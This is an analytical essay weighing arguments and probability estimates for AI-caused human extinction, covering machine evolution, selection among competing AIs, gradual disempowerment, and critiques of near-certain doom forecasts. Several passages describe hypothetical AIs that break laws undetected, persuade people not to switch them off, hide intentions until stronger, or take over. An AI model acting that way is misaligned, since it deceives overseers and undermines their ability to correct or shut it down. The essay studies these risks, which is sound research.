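Ellen himself rejects the idea of a constant advantage, because a trait that helps in one setting can be harmful in another. One copy of the sickle-cell gene, for example, protects people against malaria but is no help where there is no malaria. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, but it also makes his own conclusion harder to support, since selection that keeps changing may not push machines steadily in one direction for centuries.

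### A superintelligence that polices its own parts

One reader objected that people, despite their limitations, already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. The reader argued that a superintelligence should do better, especially if it devoted extra resources to backups and didn't push itself to its limits. A supporter of the argument responded by citing the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight. Two crashes had already led to tighter controls, but small lapses that nobody had thought to check for still combined to cause a new kind of accident.

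The example shows that control sometimes fails. Extinction would also require failures to accumulate faster than people fix them, whereas aviation accidents usually lead to repairs and new checks.

Another reader asked why an aligned AI wouldn't discover the danger and shut itself down, like a villager bitten by a werewolf who kills himself before the full moon to protect his neighbours. Landry objected that this assumes the AI cares about people and goes on caring, which contradicts the argument. Petillo thought it would depend on when the AI found out. If it was still in a laboratory, it might only have to convince its operators not to build such systems. Once it had spread around the world, shutting down could give an advantage to whichever parts were hardest to switch off.

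An aligned AI could also limit the growth of the machine economy, or leave people in charge of something the machines couldn't operate without. Then the machines would never become fully self-sufficient, and the first premise would be false.

One of Ellen's readers suggested an unchanging central controller, protected by redundant copies, that would direct more adaptable tools. Ellen argues that a controller must keep learning in order to predict the effects of a changing system, so it would need a controller of its own, and so on without end. Copies that check one another could avoid this regress, but only if they didn't all drift in the same way. The same reader worried that Ellen's argument proves too much, because it seems to imply that no such AI could have any lasting preference except for its own survival.

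### Different needs on the same planet

Silicon for computer chips melts at about 1,400 °C, and making the chips involves chemicals that are deadly to people. Petillo considers it uncontroversial that artificial systems and biological life are incompatible. But people already work in chip factories and live near them, because the heat and chemicals stay inside the equipment. Artificial systems and biological life may therefore be able to share a planet even if they need separate spaces. One reader pointed out that machines could also use the rest of the solar system.

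Ellen replied that expecting machines to leave is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Some machines might leave, but others would stay and keep spreading. Petillo similarly thinks that sceptics must explain why any part of the living world would remain off limits forever. That is a reasonable demand if nobody is in charge. If an AI or a government is there to enforce a boundary, the outcome again depends on whether it can remove trespassing machines faster than they spread.

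Some poisons might also be hard to notice. Ellen says temperature and pressure are misleading examples because machines would need countless other conditions that no controller could track. But anything lethal enough to kill everyone would probably make many people ill first. That warning would help only if people, or an AI that cared about them, still had the power to act.

A different substrate could also remove the conflict. Petillo asked whether the theory would apply to bioengineered creatures that did the work of advanced AI. A supporter answered that it would apply only to a limited extent, if at all, unless the creatures moved their minds onto machines.

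### What the impossibility claims establish

Ellen bases the fourth premise on limits to prediction. Running some programs is the quickest way to learn what they will do, and an AI that learns from the world can't predict what it will learn. Petillo gives a comparison from physics. The pressure of a gas in a container is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, but when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow until predictions of their paths are useless.

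These limits are real, but control doesn't require complete prediction. A sailor can't predict every gust of wind but stays on course by correcting for each one. Similarly, engineers might be able to check a program they designed to be checkable, even though a theorem shows that no method can check every possible program. Ellen thinks an AI constrained this strictly couldn't adapt well enough to become fully autonomous. A reader asked where exactly the trade-off between constraint and adaptability lies, since the limit might not matter in practice.

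When someone asked for a link to a proof of the fourth premise, a supporter replied that readers might not recognize it as a proof because it uses unfamiliar language and methods. He added that two careful thinkers had understood the outline of the argument with the help of three long calls. That may be true, but other people can't be almost certain of a result they have had no chance to check.

Ellen also asks whether anyone could guarantee that the chance of extinction over about 500 years would stay below some acceptable level. If nobody can, that is a strong reason not to build such machines, but failing to meet this safety standard doesn't imply that extinction is likely.

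### "At most hundreds of years"

Ellen says that fully autonomous AI would cause human extinction within "at most hundreds of years". Evolution took at least 3.4 billion years to produce a species that could cause its own extinction, but he expects machines to be much faster. His shorter version of the argument, *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, gives several reasons. Factories could produce new hardware in days, while a human generation takes about two decades. Code can cross the planet in seconds, and learning creates variants that are much less random than mutations.

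These are reasons to expect fast change, but they don't give a date. Ellen says the calculation is beyond him. Landry planned to work through some of it with the researcher Anders Sandberg at a workshop, but other discussions distracted them. One reader called Ellen's post the clearest statement of his position so far, but still expected selection to be too weak to have any measurable effect before the Sun dies.

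Ellen comes closest to giving a number when he extrapolates a trend in energy use. He says technology's energy use has grown exponentially for about 1,000 years and that, if this continues, waste heat will make Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years.

To get there in 400 years, energy use would have to grow by about 3% a year. At 2%, it would take about 600 years. Growth can't have averaged 3% over the past 1,000 years, because world energy use would then have started at about three watts. The forecast therefore depends on a recent period of fast growth continuing for centuries. Ordinary computer chips would also fail long before lead melted, so machines would have their own reason to stop. The trend would be equally dangerous without AI, so it isn't evidence that machines evolve in the way Ellen describes.

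### Selection among competing AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes competition between whole AI agents, and between the companies and armed forces that use them. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that traits carry over to the next generation, and that some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AI development to meet all three conditions because companies will give agents different tasks and rules, copy the designs that work best and abandon the others.

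An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better, and companies that use it will outcompete more careful companies. Agents that persuade people not to switch them off will also last longer. Some of this is ordinary instrumental convergence, but selection could also make such agents common even if they were rare at first.

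However, people currently choose which AIs to copy, and they can choose obedient ones, as dog breeders have done for thousands of years. Hendrycks worries that competition will take this choice away, because companies will remove human checks to save time and AIs will develop the next generation of AIs, perhaps in minutes. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on how far natural selection can explain advanced AI, describes a similar disagreement. Evolved aliens might well share human selfishness and hunger for power, but optimists deny that this reasoning applies to artificial minds.

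Hendrycks concludes that humanity could lose control of its future and that selfish AIs could pose catastrophic risks, but he calls his scenario "far from certain". He thinks people could resist these pressures by designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what AIs can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Ellen finds Hendrycks roughly right about selfishness but thinks he misses the underlying physical process, which also selects among pieces of hardware. Ellen therefore expects every safeguard to fail, including those Hendrycks proposes.

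### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did the work, much less money would reach ordinary people, and companies would have less reason to produce what those people want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

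Machines could displace humans without any AI seeking power, and making each AI obey its owner wouldn't prevent it. An obedient AI could help a company replace its staff, and a company that refused to replace anyone might lose business to a competitor that did. The changes would also reinforce each other, because companies that profited from automation could use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

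Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but may stay rich. For example, if their share of income fell from 60% to 1% while the economy grew a hundredfold, their income would be about 1.7 times as high as before. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies have outbid them for land and energy. This could happen in the example if the price of necessities rose much more than people's incomes.

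Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", which is a much weaker claim than near-certainty. Extinction would require people to lose access to food everywhere, including in places where they still own land or control a government. Even then, as after an AI takeover, anyone with power who cared enough could keep everyone alive with a tiny share of the economy.

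*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Progress might slow if societies became unstable or consumers could no longer pay for it. People might also resist, though Cappelen and his co-authors know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. Their closest example is New Jersey, which still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol.

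### Risk that builds up slowly

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh criticizes Cappelen and his co-authors for concentrating on sudden disasters. She draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which build up like a financial crisis. Over decades, banks kept less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Eventually reserves fell so low that a single shock could bring down the system. Heavy use of AI in politics, business and the armed forces could weaken a society in the same way.

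If so, a limit on how capable AI can become might not save humanity, because many weaker systems could still do the damage. Accidents would also be less likely to prompt a ban, since a fragile system can appear to recover well until it collapses. Vredenburgh suggests testing societies for hidden weaknesses, the way central banks test banks.

She also doubts that the precautionary principle would help. Roughly, this principle rules out policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. But each new AI system may add so little risk that no single decision looks reckless, even if the combined risk is large.

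Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their model already covers slow disasters because it looks thousands of years ahead. They wouldn't count it as a case of technical limits keeping people safe if fairly weak AIs wiped out humanity over hundreds of years. They add that a careful decision-maker would consider that each year of AI development makes society more dependent on AI and further development more likely. At some point the risk would exceed any acceptable level, even if nobody could tell exactly when. They agree with Vredenburgh that real politicians would find the principle hard to apply.

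The reply shows that accumulative risks fit into the model, but they could still change its estimates. If even weak AI is dangerous, technical limits are less likely to save humanity. If they offered no protection, the even-handed estimate of disaster would double, from about 6% to 12.5%.

### What would count as extinction?

Vredenburgh would also call it an existential catastrophe if people survived with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that competition for resources would leave people in that state, since an AI that left them barely enough to live on would probably have reason to take the rest. But they think different definitions of "existential risk" are useful for different purposes, rather than one being the correct definition.

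Forecasts that cover thousands of years need to define "extinction." People might change themselves through genetic engineering, add machinery to their bodies, or copy their minds onto computers. After enough generations, there might be no members of *Homo sapiens* left, even though nobody had killed them and each generation had raised the next. This resembles what biologists call pseudoextinction, in which a species disappears because its descendants have changed enough to count as a new one.

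Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that humanity will die out within 10,000 years and leave no successors, a 60% chance that it will gradually become something else, and a 10% chance that recognizable humans will still exist. Their probability of extinction is 90% if they define extinction to include gradually becoming something else, and 30% if they don't.

Whether the successors grew out of humanity or merely replaced it matters more than whether all humans die, because the last person who counted as human would eventually die in either case. A person who slowly exchanged their brain cells for electronic ones might consider themselves a survivor. An AI that took over a person's job while they and their neighbours died childless would be a successor only in that it came afterwards.

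Petillo argues that merging with machines would not avoid the danger, because a hybrid would have the same conflict inside one individual. Its biological parts would still need conditions that its artificial parts did not. If he is right, the biological parts would eventually disappear. Biological life would then end, as the theory predicts, but some individuals who had once been human might still exist.

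## What it takes to justify a probability near one

Suppose someone has an argument that extinction is 99.9% likely, and nobody can find a mistake in it. They still shouldn't be 99.9% sure of extinction, because everyone might have missed a mistake. This doubt is in addition to any uncertainty about the hazard in each century, which a careful argument would already include.

### Doubt about the argument itself

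Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were mainly worried about the opposite case, in which experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Their main example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might threaten humanity. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

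An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of X would be one in a thousand if it were. The overall probability of X is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

Ord and his colleagues point out that the same doubt pulls extremely high estimates down. Suppose you are 90% confident in an argument that makes extinction 99.9% likely, and would put the risk at 20% if the argument turned out to be wrong. Your probability of extinction should be

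0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92.

To reach 99%, you would have to be about 98.9% confident in the argument.

An argument for extinction can fail without making AI safe, so the 20% matters too. Someone with plenty of other reasons to worry might put the risk if the argument fails at 90% instead of 20%. Their overall estimate would then be about 98.9%, but most of that confidence would come from the other reasons, which would need the same scrutiny.

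Yampolskiy said he stopped short of 100% partly because his arguments might contain a mistake. For a probability of 99.99% to be right, the chance of a mistake could be at most one in 8,000, even if extinction would be certain if his argument were sound and the risk would still be 20% if it weren't. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of their papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as the top journals. Many papers with serious flaws are never retracted, so the true error rate is higher. It is hard to see why an argument about machines that don't exist yet should be more reliable than that.

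"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes in a risk estimate into errors in the calculation, the model and the background theory. Calculation errors are common even in good journals. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found that about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. The literature on AI risk also contains calculation errors. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each of four ways to avoid disaster a chance of between 5% and 25%, and they put the resulting risk of disaster at 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because four successive failures with a 75% chance each have a combined probability of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

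That slip doesn't weaken their argument. A mistake in the theory could be much more damaging and harder to spot. In his 2021 paper on power-seeking, Turner treated reward as what a trained agent pursues, and he only later came to see this as an error. A similar error in the assumptions behind an extinction forecast could undermine every step at once.

Doubt of this kind shrinks if several independent arguments support the same conclusion. If two such arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. If either would make extinction 99.9% likely, and the risk is 20% if both fail, the overall probability of extinction is 99.1%.

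Combining several arguments, such as those about power-seeking, failing safeguards and machine evolution, looks like the most promising way to get close to certainty. But these arguments aren't independent. For example, they all assume that people will build very capable machines and won't find a lasting way to control them. If each argument has a 5% chance of failing because of a shared assumption, and separate doubts lower its overall chance of holding to 90%, the chance that at least one of two such arguments holds is only about 95%.

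### Chained premises and listed escapes

Doubt about the argument limits how high the final probability can be. Most people who estimate the risk reach a figure by breaking the question into parts, and there are two common ways to do this.

One way to estimate the probability of a conclusion is to multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises, such as the steps of the argument for near-certain extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Six premises at 95% each give a combined probability of about 74%.

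The other way is to multiply the chances that each possible escape fails, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do with their four. When all four escapes have the same chance, the results are:

| Chance of each escape, if the earlier ones fail | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 99% |

The chances needn't be equal. Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone who puts most hope in alignment, giving it 50%, oversight 40%, a ban 20% and technical limits 10%. This person's estimate of the chance of disaster is about 22%. For someone who puts most hope in a ban, giving it 30%, alignment 20%, oversight 10% and technical limits 5%, the estimate is about 48%.

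Disagreements about each escape multiply into a much larger disagreement about the probability of disaster. The strong optimist thinks each of the four escapes has a 10% chance of failing, and the pessimist thinks each has a 90% chance. Their estimates differ ninefold for each escape, but disaster requires all four to fail, so the pessimist's estimate of disaster is 6,561 times as high.

The last row of the table shows how far the philosophers' arguments are from supporting near-certainty. Svarc suggests that an argument significantly challenges an escape if it makes it unreasonable to give that escape a chance of 90% or more. An argument could easily meet that standard and still leave the escape with a 50% chance. To support a probability of 99%, it would have to reduce that chance to about a quarter of one per cent, and similar arguments would have to do the same for the other three escapes.

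### What the lists leave out

Both methods use the same multiplication, since each premise in a chain is in effect a claim that some escape fails. They differ in what happens when the list of premises or escapes is incomplete, which is the subject of Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*.

A chain of premises gives only a minimum for the risk, since it leaves out other routes to disaster. If the list of escapes includes only those someone has thought of, multiplying their probabilities of failure gives a maximum, because humanity might survive in some other way. Dung recommends using both methods and placing the risk between the two results. He adds that if the minimum exceeds the maximum, at least one estimate must be wrong. For example, a 74% minimum from six premises is inconsistent with the pessimist's 66% maximum from four escapes if both concern the same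 event over the same period.

His example of a missing escape is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. This is much the same reason that no human has destroyed humanity so far. Nobody can do it alone, and it would be hard to organize a large group of people who all wanted to.

Dung says it doesn't help to complete the list with a fifth item, "any other escape", because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't thought of. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how unstable such an estimate would be. If each of the four escapes has a 50% chance, the risk of disaster is 6.25%, and adding a fifth item with the same chance lowers it to about 3.1%. But if the fifth item turned out to contain four separate escapes, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be only 0.4%.

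Grossi thinks we are in a poor position to guess what the list is missing, because people have rarely foreseen how a technology would develop. Engineers first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories initially saw no point in patenting the laser because it had no obvious use in telephones. He concludes that we probably can't give a number, or even a range, for the risk of disaster without assuming something about the escapes we don't know of.

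In their reply to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives a maximum for the risk, and they are happy to count a balance between many AIs as a fifth escape. But they doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but it would be odd if the reason were usually one you hadn't thought of.

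The comparison works because everyone has seen many people miss parties and knows the usual reasons. Nobody has seen a civilization either survive superintelligence or be destroyed by it. The reply also creates a problem for the original paper's claim that the risk of disaster is at least 5%. A maximum can't support that claim unless the omitted ways of avoiding disaster are known to be unlikely to work. If they had even a 21% combined chance of working, the even-handed estimate of 6.25% would fall below 5%.

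The claim that extinction is nearly certain is much more vulnerable. Suppose someone believes the chance of extinction is 99.9%, counting only the known ways humanity could survive. For their overall estimate to stay above 99%, the chance that humanity survives in a way nobody has thought of must be below 0.9%. Grossi's examples are a good reason not to be sure it is that low.

### Escapes that affect each other

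Unknown escapes can only lower the estimate, but some of Grossi's other points would raise it. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably need aligned AI to oversee it, so oversight is less likely to work if alignment fails. Grossi supposes that half of the chance that oversight works depends on alignment. That chance then falls from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, and the even-handed estimate of disaster rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third of the chance depends on alignment and another third on a ban, the estimate rises to 10.4%.

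The method already requires this correction, because each probability is supposed to assume that the earlier escapes have failed. But that assumption is easy to forget when choosing a number, and someone who gives each escape 50% because they have no idea has probably forgotten it.

Trying one escape can also change the chances of the others. Grossi argues that research funding largely disappeared after nuclear power accidents, which may have left the world with older and less safe reactors. An AI accident might similarly lead governments to ban research. If a powerful AI emerged anyway, mostly by improving itself, the people trying to control it would have fallen behind. The AI could also learn from historical records that humanity had tried to prevent its existence, and conclude that people were a threat.

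A failed ban could help as well as harm, though. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, says his organization's greatest hope is that a global ban would slow AI down long enough for alignment research to catch up. A ban that lasted 20 years and then collapsed might leave people much better prepared than no ban. Nobody knows whether the help or the harm would be larger, so assuming fixed chances for the four escapes is a simplification that could cause errors in either direction.

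### Does splitting an event into stages make it look unlikely?

People who expect doom have their own complaint about these methods. Harms made it in a reply to a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control through misalignment at 2.6%. The blogger's estimate has five stages:

| Way to avoid disaster, if the earlier ones fail | Chance |
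|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds artificial superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Researchers find better methods | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy", and Harms quotes three reasons he gives for distrusting it. People don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough after assuming that the earlier ones have gone badly. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who adds enough stages can make almost any event look improbable.

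The complaint about later stages is partly justified here. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods are less likely to work than they seemed. If the blogger lowered his 70% for better methods and his 60% for a shutdown to 30% each, his estimate would rise from 2.6% to about 11%. He does consider other routes to disaster, and gives a separate 8% chance to disaster through misuse.

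The blogger knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, because at each stage he already assumed that the earlier ones had failed. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story too convincing because they forget to multiply the probabilities of its parts.

The bias can also favour pessimists, as one of Harms's own examples shows. Suppose somebody divides the next hundred years into single years and guesses, for lack of a better estimate, that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. This implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. Splitting an outcome into stages that must all go the same way makes it look unlikely, whether the outcome is disaster or survival. Arguments that small risks add up over thousands of years can be abused in the same way, since a guess of 1% a century seems modest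 but has large consequences.

However, correcting for the fallacy isn't enough to justify 99%. An outcome that requires several things to happen can't be more likely than the least likely of them, however closely they are connected. If the blogger decided that better methods and a shutdown were both certain to fail, his estimate would rise to only about 22%, because he gives ordinary training a 70% chance of success. A pessimist therefore has to argue that each necessary step is at least 99% likely, or that there are so many routes to extinction that no particular step is necessary.

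### Predicting the end without predicting the path

Yudkowsky and Soares take the second option. They call some predictions "easy calls" because the outcome is clear even when the details are not. Quirk's mostly favourable review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the passage where they introduce the idea. Everybody knows that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, although nobody can work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes. If you buy a lottery ticket, the uncertainty about which numbers you will choose and which will win supports a strong prediction that you will lose. They regard the route that AI development will take as a hard call, but extinction as an easy one if someone builds a superintelligence.

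This is the best case for near-certainty, because it answers the objection that a long story has many places to go wrong. Suppose there are a thousand possible stories about superintelligence, all equally likely. Each has only a 0.1% chance of coming true, but if 990 of them end in extinction, extinction is 99% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the fictional takeover in the middle of their book. In *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that each choice they made in writing the story may seem plausible, but a few such choices make the whole story very unlikely. They think other stories would end just as badly.

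Someone can be certain that something will happen without knowing when. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute could decay in the next second or in five minutes, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares can regard the prediction as easy without giving a date.

The argument depends on what share of the possible paths ends in extinction. Physicists can be confident that an ice cube will melt in hot water because its molecules have vastly more possible arrangements as water than as ice, and nothing in the glass favours the frozen ones. Anyone can work out the odds of a lottery by counting the tickets. Nobody can count the possible futures of AI in this way, and developers are working hard to make some of them more likely than others. They may fail, but the number of bad futures doesn't show that they will, just as the number of possible bad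 goals doesn't show that training will produce one.

### What a chess engine can and can't tell us

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. They point out that a person playing Stockfish can't predict its moves without being at least as good at chess, but can easily predict that it will win. They think the smarter AIs are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

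The comparison supports one step in the argument well, which is that a superintelligence trying to defeat humanity from a reasonable starting position would probably win, even though nobody can say how. It would have many ways to win and would need only one to work. Quirk accepts this part of the book, which compares people facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs facing guns.

Skill isn't enough in every position, however. Stockfish can't win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A superintelligence running on computers that people own, power and can switch off might also start in a weak position. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that it could hide its intentions until its position improved, as the patient AI did in the section on how far ahead an AI looks. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people would treat the AI, and Stockfish's success at chess is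 no evidence for it.

The comparison also assumes a conflict. We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers chose it, and the rules of chess make every win for one player a loss for the other. Yudkowsky used a more cooperative example in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. When a friend drives him to the airport, he can't predict the turns but knows they will arrive, because the friend has agreed to take him there. If he didn't know where the driver wanted to go, the driver's skill wouldn't help him predict where they would end up.

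Even if we can predict that a superintelligence would achieve its goals, we can predict human extinction only if achieving those goals would involve it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that it would, but they base this on the disputed claims about misalignment and instrumental convergence. In his review for Lawfare, Kraus says their book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The chess comparison helps answer only the second of these questions.

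An AI could also defeat humanity without killing everyone. Stockfish often checkmates opponents who still have many pieces on the board, and Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Suppose a superintelligence is 99.9% certain to win any conflict with humanity. If there is a 90% chance of such a conflict, and a 90% chance that victory would lead to everyone's death, the probability of extinction is about 81%, and it would still be about 81% if victory were certain.

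Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found it applied to predictions about your next lottery ticket and your chances against Stockfish. He also found it applied to the predictions that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, that it will not dutifully serve its creators, and that it will transform the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors. He agrees that it could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it would not serve its creators.

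The list also includes two earlier predictions about AI. One, from 1975, was that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. The other, from 2006, was that a superintelligence would be able to predict how certain proteins fold. AI has since done both. But these predictions were about what machines would be able to do. The most disputed predictions in the book are about what a machine would choose to do, and people have much less experience making predictions of that kind.

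Yudkowsky and Soares admit that even easy predictions can be wrong. Their example is Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. They mention her near the end of their book as a reason for hope.

### A claim about the world or a level of confidence

Many reviewers have called the book overconfident. Quirk thinks the comparison with melting ice suggests a certainty close to that of a natural law, and he finds it smug. Harms replies that critics who say this misunderstand the book. Its thesis, he says, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should assign this claim a probability above 90%.

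The distinction is real, because "the bridge will collapse" is a claim about a bridge and can be true even if the engineer who makes it has shown you only half of the calculations. Your uncertainty doesn't refute it. But Harms concedes that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, because no single book on a controversial subject should make its readers extremely confident.

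This is a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't fully answer the reviewers. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the thesis as an easy call and compare it to predicting that ice will melt or that a lottery ticket will lose, which are claims about how sure one can be. Someone who says flatly that everyone will die also implies that they have good enough reasons to say it, and a reviewer can reasonably ask what those reasons are.

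Harms answers that the authors' pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. That is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that a workable method of alignment exists, and that the researchers had an 80% chance of finding it if it does. Their failure should lower your estimate to about 17%. To lower it to 1%, you would have to think they had a 99% chance of finding it. Few people would say that of a small group of researchers who did much of their work before today's AI systems existed.

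Readers can't examine those years of work themselves, so how far they should trust the conclusion depends partly on the judgement of the people who drew it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has a poor record. It draws on old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, which gave its author the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. By its account, the older beliefs turned out to be wrong, and most of those still unresolved look overconfident in hindsight.

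Harms considers attacks on the authors' confidence ad hominem because they have no bearing on whether the thesis is true. This is right about the book's arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on who wrote them. But when Harms asks readers to give weight to the authors' experience, a record of failed predictions is relevant to how much weight it deserves.

He also points out, fairly, that a blogger who puts the risk at 2.6% is 97.4% confident that misalignment won't cause a disaster, which is further from even odds than MIRI's estimate of "upward of 90%". The blogger should also account for doubt about his own argument. If he is 90% confident in his five stages and would put the risk at 20% if they were badly wrong, his estimate should rise to about 4.3%.

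Yudkowsky dislikes being asked for a probability of doom. In remarks collected in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he says people should discuss the factual questions and combine the answers into a guess only at the very end. This would avoid many of the confusions between different events, conditions and periods. But he has given figures himself, including the 99.5% chance that AI will kill Kevin Roose, and a figure that high requires nearly certain answers to those factual questions.

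A commenter on the same post saw a problem with limiting the claim to present techniques. Nobody will build a superintelligence with exactly today's techniques, the commenter argued, so much of the question is whether the methods people do use will be different enough to be safe. Harms thinks the way AI works could change fundamentally several times before anyone builds a superintelligence, and gives less than a 70% chance that training on human ratings, a standard method today, will play a meaningful part in making one. If he is right, evidence about the faults of current training supports a confident forecast about systems built the same way, but a less confident one about the systems developers will actually build.

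Some readers accept the book's warning without thinking extinction is certain. The sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong changes the book's title to "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies", but still concludes that building a superintelligence under anything like current conditions would be highly unwise.

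## What forecasters say about different periods

A longer forecast period can never lower the probability of extinction, because if humanity has died out by 2100, it will still be extinct in 3000. Researchers have asked people for estimates over different periods, so we can check whether the answers follow this rule and how fast they rise as the period gets longer.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an exceptionally accurate record on short-term questions, mostly about world politics. Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster said 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The median AI expert said 0.35%, 5% and 12%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median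 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

Both groups' estimates rise with time, as they should, but the experts' are much higher, and months of discussion hardly changed that.

### This century and the next thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second study, which the institute ran to find out why the two sides disagreed. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the concerned group were recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by others in the effective altruism movement. Because the researchers chose participants who disagreed, the results don't show what experts in general believe.

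The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and productive wouldn't count. During the study, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The most pessimistic of the 22 participants fell from 65% to 55%, partly because they came to think it more likely that an AI could take over without killing everyone.

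A participant suggested also asking about later centuries and milder disasters. The researchers grouped together extinction caused by AI, a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level, and a fall in typical wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale. These were the medians:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
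| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% instead of 30%. Each figure is a separate median, and medians needn't add up, so none of the sceptics necessarily made a mistake.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are nearly the same. They disagree largely about timing, and one sceptic said his view would be very different "if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". The median sceptic chose 2450 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median concerned participant chose 2045.

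However, they agree about a much broader event than extinction. The median probabilities that a powerful AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%. Nobody gave separate figures for extinction after 2100. Most of the sceptics' 30% could come from disasters that humanity would survive.

The table also shows how each group expects the risk to change over time. Taken at face value, the concerned group's figures imply a 35% risk before 2100, about 5% in the 22nd century if none of these outcomes has happened by then, and about 0.2% a century after that. This is close to Ord's picture of a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. The sceptics' figures imply about 13% in the 22nd century and between 3% and 4% a century afterwards. If that rate continued, the total would reach 99% roughly 12,000 years after 3023, even counting the milder disasters.

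### With and without a hundred-year limit

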